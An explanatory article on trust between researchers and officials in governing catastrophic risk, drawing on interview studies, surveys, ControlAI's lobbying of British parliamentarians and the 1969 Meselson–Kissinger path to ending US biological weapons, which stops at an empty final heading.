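# Trust between academics and policymakers in the governance of catastrophic risk

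## What trust means here and why evidence on catastrophic risk depends on it

Trust between academics and policymakers is the willingness of officials to rely on researchers whose work they cannot fully check, and of researchers to rely on officials in return. Governments need it whenever a decision depends on specialist knowledge, such as setting a fishing quota or approving a vaccine. They need more of it when governing catastrophic risk, which means preventing or preparing for events that could kill a large part of humanity. Most such events are rare or have never happened, so officials cannot judge experts in the usual way, by waiting to see whether they were right.

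### The risks, the people and the reliance

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Proposed minimum thresholds for a catastrophe vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has limited existential risk to extinction and defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate and threats from emerging technologies.

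A policymaker is anyone who makes or shapes government decisions, including ministers, legislators, their staff, civil servants and officials of international bodies. Some research on trust defines the term more narrowly. *Climate scientists and policymakers need to trust each other* (Colvin, Cvitanovic and colleagues, 2017) uses it only for civil servants who work on climate policy.

*Trust at the interface of environmental research and policy* (Karcher and Shellock, 2022) defines trust as a state in which one party accepts some vulnerability because it has positive expectations of another. Vulnerability is essential, since an official who could check everything would not need to trust the researcher. An official who acts on bad advice may waste money or leave a population unprotected, and a researcher who shares findings may see a ministry suppress or distort them.

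Trustworthiness means deserving to be relied on, through competence, honesty and freedom from hidden interests. Oliver and Pearce (2023), in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, found that people trust institutions they see as competent, honest and responsible. Those perceptions can be wrong, so a fluent adviser with a weak case can win trust and a careful one with no connections can fail to. Ralf Lindner, a German researcher on science policy, therefore prefers to ask whether trust is warranted, as the European Commission's *Trust as a Governance Challenge for Science-for-Policy Ecosystems* (2025) reports. Scharfbillig, Allegra and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Science for Policy Nexus*, describe outright distrust as an active expectation of ill intent. An official who has never heard of a researcher is therefore better placed to trust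 them than one who takes them for a lobbyist.

### Trust in a person, an organisation or a process

*Trust at the science-policy interface* (Cvitanovic and Shellock, 2021) identifies three levels at which officials can place their trust. It draws on a study of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on the oceans and their fish.

Trust in a person is the most familiar kind. In 2020 the Dutch government took its advice on Covid-19 directly from Jaap van Dissel, the head of infectious disease at the national public health institute. Van Dissel maintained that face masks did very little, even as evidence grew that the virus spread through fine airborne particles. The European Commission report uses the episode to show that an individual expert's standing can fail to reflect the current state of the science.

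Trust in an organisation depends on its reputation. Interviewees told Karcher and Shellock that governments treat the marine council as a brand of independent advice, whoever is on its staff. Trust in a process depends even less on individuals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has peer review and rules for choosing participants. An official who could not name one of its authors can still rely on a report because of these procedures.

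A relationship of trust between two people can end when either changes job, which is why Colvin and colleagues want staff to hand their contacts on to their successors. An organisation's reputation survives staff turnover, although a serious mistake can still damage it.

### What officials look for in advice

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined water management, crop research, weather forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that people act on advice only if it is salient, credible and legitimate.

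Credibility means that users judge the advice to be sound. A farmer can judge a drought forecaster by comparing several years of forecasts with the seasons that followed. Relevance, which the researchers call salience, means that the advice bears on a decision the user actually faces. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it answered questions that interested them little, and they largely ignored it. Legitimacy means that users think the process was fair, and an objection to the process can be valid even if every figure in the report is right. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

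Doing well on two of these does not make up for failing on the third, and improving one can damage another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials to protect their independence may produce rigorous research that doesn't address what officials need to know. This framework is based on cases from farming and the environment, so applying it to weapons or engineered viruses is an extrapolation, though probably a safe one.

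Officials who cannot follow the science judge its credibility mostly by proxy, as Cash and colleagues put it. They look at who took part, how the participants worked, and whether the organisation has been right before. On catastrophic risk, organisations usually have no such track record.

### Why catastrophic risk makes this harder

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. It quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Researchers work around this by extrapolating from smaller events, or by splitting an unprecedented disaster into a chain of steps and multiplying the probabilities. The second method can be very sensitive to its inputs. Two groups of scientists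 estimated the chance that experiments on altered influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of containment, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. An official given both estimates could not decide between them just by reading them more carefully.

The historical record is also biased, because a disaster that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it. But asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave traces from which researchers can calculate their frequency, so officials need less trust when assessing those hazards. Even so, volcanologists tend to find one widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions too pessimistic.

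Officials who have no record to consult also have little expert consensus to rely on. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together specialists in these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with money on offer for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. Among the general public, estimates of extinction risk also varied with the wording of the question, falling by six orders of magnitude when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect on the tournament's participants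 was probably smaller.

So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions, which an official can check, is little help in deciding whom to believe about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two after 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Both superforecasters and specialists also badly underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

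Terms in office are also short. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a government with a four-year term has about a 96% chance of not seeing it, whether or not it heeded the warning. When a precaution works, the result looks the same as if the danger had never existed. Kyte (2020), in *Bridging the Science-Policy Divide*, makes the related complaint that climate change and mass extinction fit badly with the short cycles of politics and finance.

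Secrecy removes some of the remaining ways to check evidence on catastrophic risk. Advice on building trust usually begins with publishing the data and letting outsiders review how the work was done. But a researcher who has worked out how to make a virus more dangerous should not publish the method, and a defence ministry will not release its intelligence on another country's weapons. Sometimes officials hold the secret, and academics have to trust them.

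Finally, the claims sound extreme. Sagan thought they ought to meet a higher standard of evidence than ordinary claims, and Beard and colleagues criticise their own field for repeating poorly made estimates when better ones exist. A sceptical official may therefore be reasonable. Governments still want numbers, and the U.S. Code requires a report on these risks every ten years that includes expert estimates. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six dangers but gives likelihoods only where RAND thought that feasible.

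### What a warning is worth

How much a warning should change an official's mind depends on how reliable the adviser is. Suppose an official thinks a certain danger has a 1% chance of being real, and a careful adviser warns of 90% of dangers that are real and 5% of those that are not. Out of 10,000 dangers like this one, 100 are real and 9,900 are not. The adviser warns about 90 of the real ones and 495 of the others, so 90 of the 585 warnings are correct. After hearing a warning, the official should put the chance at 90/585, or about 15%.

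An alarmist may use exactly the same words as the first adviser and also catch 90% of the real dangers, but warn in 60% of the false cases. The 90 correct warnings are then mixed with 5,940 mistaken ones, so a warning raises the chance that the danger is real to only about 1.5%.

| Who gives the warning | Warnings about real dangers | Warnings about false ones | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
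| Careful adviser | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Alarmist | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% |
| Equally likely to be either | 90 | about 3,218 | 2.7% |

In the last row, an official who thinks the adviser is equally likely to be careful or alarmist ends up at 2.7%, far below the midpoint of the other two results, so even moderate doubt about the adviser removes most of the warning's effect. With weather forecasts, the official could settle that doubt by counting false alarms, but with catastrophic risk the official has to take the false-alarm rate on trust too.

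Because real dangers are rare, more than five in six of even the careful adviser's warnings are wrong, so an official who drops advisers after a false alarm will drop good ones. The official's initial estimate of the risk matters as much. An official who starts at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred reaches only about 1.8% after the careful adviser's warning. Beard and colleagues note that such prior beliefs carry unusual weight in this field because there is so little evidence to correct them. Whether 15%, or even 1.8%, is enough to justify action depends on what the precaution costs and how bad the disaster would be, which this calculation does not include.

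### From a meeting to a smaller risk

Splitting the path from research to safety into five steps makes claims of influence easier to test. First, a researcher briefs an official, or an official reads a paper. Second, the official's beliefs change. Third, the wording of a speech, a strategy or a bill changes. Fourth, a government adopts a policy. Fifth, the policy reduces the risk. Research can stall at any step, and success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. The American law of 2022 reached the fourth step, since it obliges the government to assess catastrophic risks, but an assessment does not by itself reduce those risks.

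The middle of this path, where research enters what policymakers believe, write or decide, is usually called evidence uptake. Every step also raises the question of what would have happened without the advice or the relationship. For example, a minister may value a briefing on a treaty but would have signed the treaty without it.

Officials also use research for different purposes. They may use it to make a decision, as when they base the number of vaccine doses they buy on an estimate of the vaccine's effect. It may change how they understand a problem without leading to any particular decision, or they may use it to justify a choice they have already made. Scharfbillig and colleagues report a fairly consistent view that many policymakers, and especially politicians, use evidence in this last way. One remark they collected was "I am open to all evidence confirming what I already know".

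It is hard to tell from documents whether research influenced a decision or was used to justify one already made, because a report may cite a researcher and a minister may thank them in either case. An official who rejects a researcher's advice does not necessarily distrust the researcher. The official may fully believe them and still choose otherwise for reasons of cost, law or public consent.

### Brokers and advocates

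In a 2007 book, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished several roles a scientist can take towards government. An honest broker widens and clarifies the options, while an issue advocate argues for one of them. On risky virus research, a broker might set out a ban, a licensing scheme and stricter laboratory rules, with the likely effects of each, whereas an advocate would press for the ban. One of the marine advisers quoted by Karcher and Shellock favours the broker's role: "Our job is not to say what they should do".

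Advocacy that passes for neutral advice threatens trust more than open advocacy does, because an official who discovers it has to discount everything the adviser said before. An open advocate can be perfectly honest, but Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that even open advocacy can lower trust in science, and that research seems to support this.

The distinction blurs in practice because deciding how much evidence is enough, or how much risk is acceptable, is partly a value judgement. People who study human extinction generally want to prevent it, and hardly any official expects them to be neutral about that goal. But officials need to know whether an adviser's preference for a particular remedy has influenced the estimate of the danger. A researcher who only lists options, on the other hand, may fail to tell officials how worried to be.

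A knowledge broker is a person or body whose job is to connect researchers with policymakers, for example by finding the right specialist for a parliamentary committee. The term is distinct from "honest broker", because a knowledge broker can act either as an honest broker or as an advocate.

### Too much trust

Lacey, Howden and colleagues argue in *Understanding and managing trust at the climate science–policy interface*, and in a summary for The Conversation, that trust can create risk as well as manage it. Most writing on the subject treats trust as something to increase. When a relationship goes well for years, each side comes to believe the other is trustworthy, and that belief then sustains itself. The official stops looking for errors or misconduct, which the researchers call blind faith. In a form of capture, a favoured scientist may promote a single line of research and leave out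 the rest of the field, while the official tells only favourites about future funding. In cognitive lock-in, the official sticks with a failing policy out of commitment to the person who first recommended it. Each side may also ask too much of the other, such as confidential information or results by an impossible deadline.

Their remedy is "optimal trust", which keeps information flowing but adds peer review, clear expectations and some monitoring of the relationship. The argument is persuasive, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Its central example is hypothetical, and its main real one comes from the Pacific, where forecasters reportedly make too little use of advanced climate tools, partly because long-trusted relationships keep them using simpler ones. The workshop behind the report by Scharfbillig and colleagues concluded that no level of trust is definitively right,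 and favoured a sceptical kind that leaves room for verification. It also found that policymakers' trust in scientists has been studied far less than the public's.

Excessive trust is probably more dangerous on catastrophic risk than on climate forecasting, because mistakes can stay hidden for longer. Errors in a seasonal forecast become clear within months, but a bad estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic may never be exposed. If the few available specialists all know one another, officials can also mistake groupthink, of the kind that critics later found in British pandemic planning, for consensus. Karcher and Shellock warn about decision-makers who keep returning to the same person without looking for a better source. For an official with one trusted adviser on such a danger, the easiest safeguard is a second adviser who does not work with the first.

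## What officials and scientists say in interviews about catastrophic risk

Officials rarely write down why they believed one researcher and ignored another, so finding out means asking them. Few people have done this for catastrophic risk. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who help govern artificial intelligence or biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams then published a companion study of scientists.

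### Who the sixteen were

Some interviewees were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others came from companies and civil society groups. Not all worked on catastrophes. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and direct approaches to organisations, then followed up names that interviewees suggested (snowball sampling). They held the interviews from late 2019 through 2020, so the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments handle them, and what obstacles governments face.

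The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with codes, then merged the codes or nested them under one another until broader themes appeared. For example, they placed remarks about disasters spurring governments to act under "reactiveness", which they placed under "scepticism". This method finds patterns of reasoning but doesn't measure how common they are, and another pair of readers might have sorted the passages differently.

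Sixteen interviews can still reveal a good deal. If a fifth of all officials hold some view, a random sample of 16 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁶), but this sample was not random. The interviewees presumably think better of academics than their colleagues do, because they know the researchers, or know someone who does, and were willing to spend an hour discussing catastrophic risk. Officials who consider the subject nonsense would be especially useful to hear from in a study of trust, but hard to recruit this way. About a dozen of the quoted remarks come from two interviewees, both with United Nations experience. Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their findings generalise to all policymakers.

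### Scepticism, realism and the dislike of grand designs

The interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late", a UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 an epidemiologist who advises governments feared that the world would prepare for pandemics only after one had struck, just as the United States had prepared for terrorism only after the attacks of September 2001.

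People like the interviewees already think governments are unprepared, so researchers don't need to convince them. They are more likely to want to hear what they can do about it. Nathan and Hyams noticed that several interviewees moved quickly from discussing threats to discussing achievable actions, a habit they call the problem-solving mindset.

Nathan and Hyams call a second theme "realism", meaning the interviewees' sharp awareness of what politics allows. The UN health lead pointed out that a government whose country makes a scarce medical product will serve its own citizens first, whatever agreements it has signed. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-setters treat emergencies as unpredictable one-offs. A former government researcher thought that lack of time might matter as much as power politics, and compared lawmakers to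 single parents with three jobs. None of these comments is a complaint about researchers. Nathan and Hyams see a parallel in climate policy, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science without acting decisively, and more trust in scientists would do little to change that.

Some interviewees also disliked schemes that start with an abstract design for a new system. Nathan and Hyams call this a "Burkean mood", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of remaking society from first principles. The UN health lead had seen too many turf battles and said that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". The academic literature, by contrast, includes proposals as sweeping as a world government with unprecedented surveillance. Several scholars favour the milder idea of a commissioner for future generations, but interviewees did not raise even that on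 their own. Researchers will probably get a better hearing for a change to an existing rule than for a new institution.

### Small conversations and a changed directive

Despite this pessimism, many interviewees thought individuals could make a difference, a theme that Nathan and Hyams call "influence". One, an international civil servant, stressed the importance of "micro-conversations" with people who might later advise a government or run a sovereign wealth fund. The interviewee said that slightly changing how such a person sees the world might be the most influential thing the interviewee ever did, "but I'll never know". The same interviewee thought individuals can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, which is a reason for researchers to get to know officials before an issue becomes prominent.

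Another interviewee, who works to influence legislators, described a senior congressional aide who came to believe that certain aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The interviewee said the member of Congress the aide worked for neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The interviewee helped the aide change a small piece of wording in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to research on the ethics of the subject.

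The aide trusted the interviewee and the legislator presumably trusted the aide, which was apparently enough for the legislator to act. The story illustrates well why researchers cultivate legislators' staff, but it is weak evidence of impact. It comes from the person who takes credit for the change, and Nathan and Hyams identify neither the directive nor the sum, so nobody can check whether the money would have come anyway. It is also a little uncomfortable as a success story, because the legislator directed public money without having followed the argument.

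Interviewees were often more hopeful about "governance outside government", meaning codes of conduct, technical standards, and the conditions that research funders and investors can set. Some of these hopeful interviewees lead non-governmental organisations. A researcher whom a ministry has turned away may find a funder or standards body easier to reach. But one director warned that a country that introduces safeguards on its own may drive businesses elsewhere.

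### Does the phrase "catastrophic risk" open doors or close them?

Nathan and Hyams found that interviewees had mixed feelings about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One thought that it "scares" senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with terms they already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in three to five years someone working on catastrophic and existential risk could say so to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper".

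Both thought that the phrase put people off at the time, but they differed over whether to replace it or make it respectable. Both were predicting how generals or senior leaders would react, and neither was speaking as one of them.

Milder wording has a drawback too. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that association with science fiction may stop people from taking existential risk from AI seriously enough. They also cite an argument that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If researchers routinely do this, an official who hears a mild phrase cannot tell whether the danger is small or the researcher is understating it.

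The vocabulary has since spread to the American law of 2022 and elsewhere. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, reports that a congressional roundtable on AI in April 2026 turned "toward the existential", although members also worried about chatbots handling government data. British ministers tend to use their own terms. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI, the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a "chronic risk".

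The best evidence that blunt language can work comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's briefings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign a statement that mentioned extinction, but one in three did. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by May 2026 and puts the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who had not backed the campaign before a meeting. Both writers acknowledge that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

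So the word "extinction" does not always put parliamentarians off. But those who disliked the subject could ignore the invitation, and no comparison group heard a milder version. An alarming word seems safer for a politician to repeat when someone eminent has used it first, and ControlAI takes care over who makes the claim. Having found that an advocate who says "AI poses an extinction risk" has to prove it on the spot, García Martínez shows parliamentarians a 2023 warning signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI's statement also notes that these people have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, so a politician can sign it without personally estimating the risk. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had likewise mentioned the influence of speeches and articles by eminent figures such as Henry Kissinger.

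Signatures also do not change policy by themselves. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

Nathan and Hyams suggested that the language of catastrophe might make it harder to persuade people inside government but help to raise public awareness. Later evidence complicates this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. On an index of how willing each AI harm made people to act, human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, while environmental harm scored 100. The post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United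 States, in which stories of existential risk did raise concern about catastrophe. People may well worry about extinction without doing anything about it.

### How scientists see policy

Some of the policymakers complained that officials defer too readily to technical experts, who then overrate their own grasp of policy. For the companion study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. They again recruited through contacts and snowballing, but also looked for people to fill gaps in the sample. Four fifths of the researchers worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

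The scientists often sounded more bored by policy than distrustful of it. One senior AI researcher found the subject "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it. Nathan and Hyams call this the engineering mindset, in which curiosity about how things work crowds out interest in the rules that should govern them. But another researcher said that most people who advance AI capabilities would oppose any governance of their work. A leading biologist said that some colleagues did not want outside control, but he also complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us".

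The scientists seldom accused officials of bad intentions. The bigger problem for an official looking for advice may be that the best-qualified people aren't interested or have left. One interviewee said that technical experts with some interest in policy were moving from Washington to California for the salaries.

Yet interviewees who described their colleagues as indifferent tended to call themselves exceptions, and readily discussed screening DNA orders or limiting what journals publish. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted those who care. If the first explanation is right, an official who approaches scientists individually will find more of them willing to help than their reputation suggests. The interviewees were often most critical of fields close to their own, so officials may hear the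 frankest warnings about a technology from people who do not build it.

A scientist may also have a good reason to stay silent. One interviewee argued that warning the world about a destructive and easily accessible technology encourages other academics to explore it. Officials therefore cannot assume that a technology is safe because scientists have not warned about it.

An AI expert's prominence is a poor guide to how closely they have studied AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek the arguments out. An official who consults one famous computer scientist may get the opinion of someone who has barely studied the risks.

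### What the surveys add

Surveys of officials are larger than interview studies, though not always more representative. Surveys on AI were rare until recently. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, cites only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject. In that study, Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery, and approval varied widely by use.

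For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most (87%) had served in government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the work.

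The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, so evidently many who expect a loss of control do not expect it to wipe out humanity.

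In the survey, 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Of these, 61% (about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample) put the risk at or above their acceptable level. About 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and another 16% chose the same range for both. The finding suggests unease among people who think about AI for a living, but it does not show what most national security officials believe.

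More than 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. By contrast, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots. A briefing that suits one group would probably fail with the other.

In written comments, a minority of respondents rejected the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with human-level ability in every domain, and some suspected companies of defining it to attract investment. Many complained that government lacks the expertise to test AI systems and has to trust companies' claims. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several wanted more government-funded research into where AI fails, which would give officials a source of information other than the companies.

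## Matthew Meselson, Henry Kissinger and the end of the US biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Accounts of the decision often credit Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. These accounts can be checked, unlike the story Nathan and Hyams heard about the congressional aide, because the people involved left memos, letters and notes of telephone calls, many of them now declassified.

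The programme they ended included a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah, both run by the Army Chemical Corps, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The Army also had a factory for germ weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

### The review of 1969

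The Pentagon requested the review. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote to Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". On 28 May Kissinger issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, which told the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and other agencies to report by 5 September on the threat from other countries, the military usefulness of the weapons, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The United States had signed this 1925 treaty, which forbids using chemical and biological weapons in war, but had not ratified it.

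The Defense Department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month. Laird wanted a say in what his officials wrote. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of document summaries, quotes his handwritten note to one official: "As you know I requested this study and I'm most interested in it".

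Meanwhile, the President's Science Advisory Committee had finished its own study, which recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises the memo of 22 October in which Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to accept these recommendations. DuBridge also wanted plenty of publicity, to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

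During the review, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, that set out the scientific objections to germ weapons, some military and some medical. Germs take days to make people ill, which limits their use on a battlefield. Their effects are hard to predict, so a weapon meant only to incapacitate might kill a great many soldiers and civilians, or disable too few to matter. A disease that is not normally very contagious might spread far beyond the target when an army releases it in unnatural quantities, or might remain as a long-term epidemic hazard.

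On 30 October Kissinger chaired a 90-minute meeting of officials in the White House Situation Room. National Security Council staff had written in a summary for the meeting that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. The group sent the draft report back for reworking, according to the council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969).

By mid-November the main disagreement on biological weapons was inside the Pentagon, between Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the memo in which Kissinger laid out four options for Nixon on 17 November:

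- keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons
- keep only the incapacitating ones
- keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence
- limit research to defence and to guarding against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it. The memo also gives the arguments for keeping the weapons: a lethal capability might deter a biological attack and would take a long time to rebuild, and incapacitating germs could help in an amphibious landing. But nuclear weapons already deterred such an attack, and using germs first would risk escalation, and most nations would consider it illegal. Laird also wanted to destroy the mustard gas, but the Chiefs wanted to keep it until something better was ready.

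Nixon's principal advisers met on 18 November. According to the State Department's summary, they mostly discussed chemical weapons, the Geneva Protocol and tear gas, which suggests that the biological question was already close to settled. A week later Nixon renounced every kind of biological warfare and confined research to defence. Kissinger recorded these decisions in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, along with decisions to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and to support the aims of a British draft treaty against biological weapons. The United States kept its nerve gas and promised only that it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals.

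### How Meselson came to be heard

Meselson started working on biological weapons by accident. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls taking a summer job in 1963 at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His superiors assigned him nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject, so he asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. He had a top-secret clearance, and on a visit to Fort Detrick a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows where the Army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

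Meselson thought the United States should not make biological weapons precisely because they were cheap. It could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap way to kill a city's population. Officials could accept this argument without being pacifists or holding any view about the morality of germ warfare, and they could follow nearly all of it without knowing any biology. They had to take the biologist's word that the weapons could work and that poorer countries could copy them, but the Army was very unlikely to deny the first point because it had spent years trying to make them work.

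Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard, where they worked in neighbouring buildings and ate lunch at the same place. From 1966 he attended Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control, and at a conference in Europe he drove Kissinger around because Kissinger had no car. After Nixon's election they bumped into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

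It is less clear how close they were. In the interview Meselson says that they were already good friends. But when the New York Times called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour in November 1969, he wrote to Kissinger that he "would be very glad if it were true" and that he did not know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. He was apologising for any embarrassment the article had caused, so he may have been playing the friendship down. Still, the letter is a better guide to 1969 than a memory from more than half a century later. Lunches and a seminar seem to have been enough for Kissinger to take Meselson's papers seriously.

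Meselson also tried to persuade people other than Kissinger. He got to know senators' young legislative assistants, who were easy to see because they were always looking for ideas for their bosses, and he testified before William Fulbright's Foreign Relations Committee. On 25 July 1969 he and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired a private one-day meeting on chemical and biological warfare. The 29 participants included biologists, lawyers, political scientists, disarmament experts and Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff. Five days later Guhin sent Meselson a letter about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol, and the letter is now in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* and related files.

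The Salk Institute co-sponsored the meeting, and its president, Joseph Slater, reported on it to Kissinger a month later. Slater (1969) wrote that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had one. He singled out a proposal by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States simply announce a ban on its own biological weapons. Nixon did much the same in November, except that he kept research for defence, which Wiggins would also have banned.

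The group's concession on chemical weapons probably helped its credibility, since nobody could dismiss the group as opposed to every weapon. But Kissinger was in no hurry to meet its members. He thanked Slater in September and said the government would consider the suggestions in its study. In January 1970 he was still apologising to Meselson for not having arranged a meeting with the group.

### What Kissinger said the paper was good for

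Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement, and a White House note of the call survives. Meselson was delighted. He had already told the New York Times and the Washington Post that these were sound decisions based on objective military and political considerations, and that the only remaining problem was chemical warfare. When he asked whether his paper had been useful, Kissinger said it was good because it showed "the outside and inside communities working together". Kissinger added that they had done it quietly, which made it hard for anyone to mobilise objections.

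Taken at face value, Kissinger's remark describes a political use of research, in which a respected outsider's support makes a decision easier to defend. He did not say that the paper had taught him anything or changed his mind, and he may have been making conversation with a man who had just praised the administration to two newspapers. In the same call he complained that whenever his colleagues did something difficult, liberals criticised them for not going further. Meselson wanted the administration to go further on chemical weapons, but he had still praised the decisions strongly. Within days Kissinger sent Nixon a list of distinguished people, including Meselson, who had written or called to praise the decision.

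Keeping the advice private also had drawbacks. Private advice is harder for outsiders to correct, and people who would have objected may later feel that the process was unfair, which is the legitimacy problem that Cash and colleagues describe. The damage here was limited because the Joint Chiefs were able to put their objections to the President.

### Would Nixon have done it anyway?

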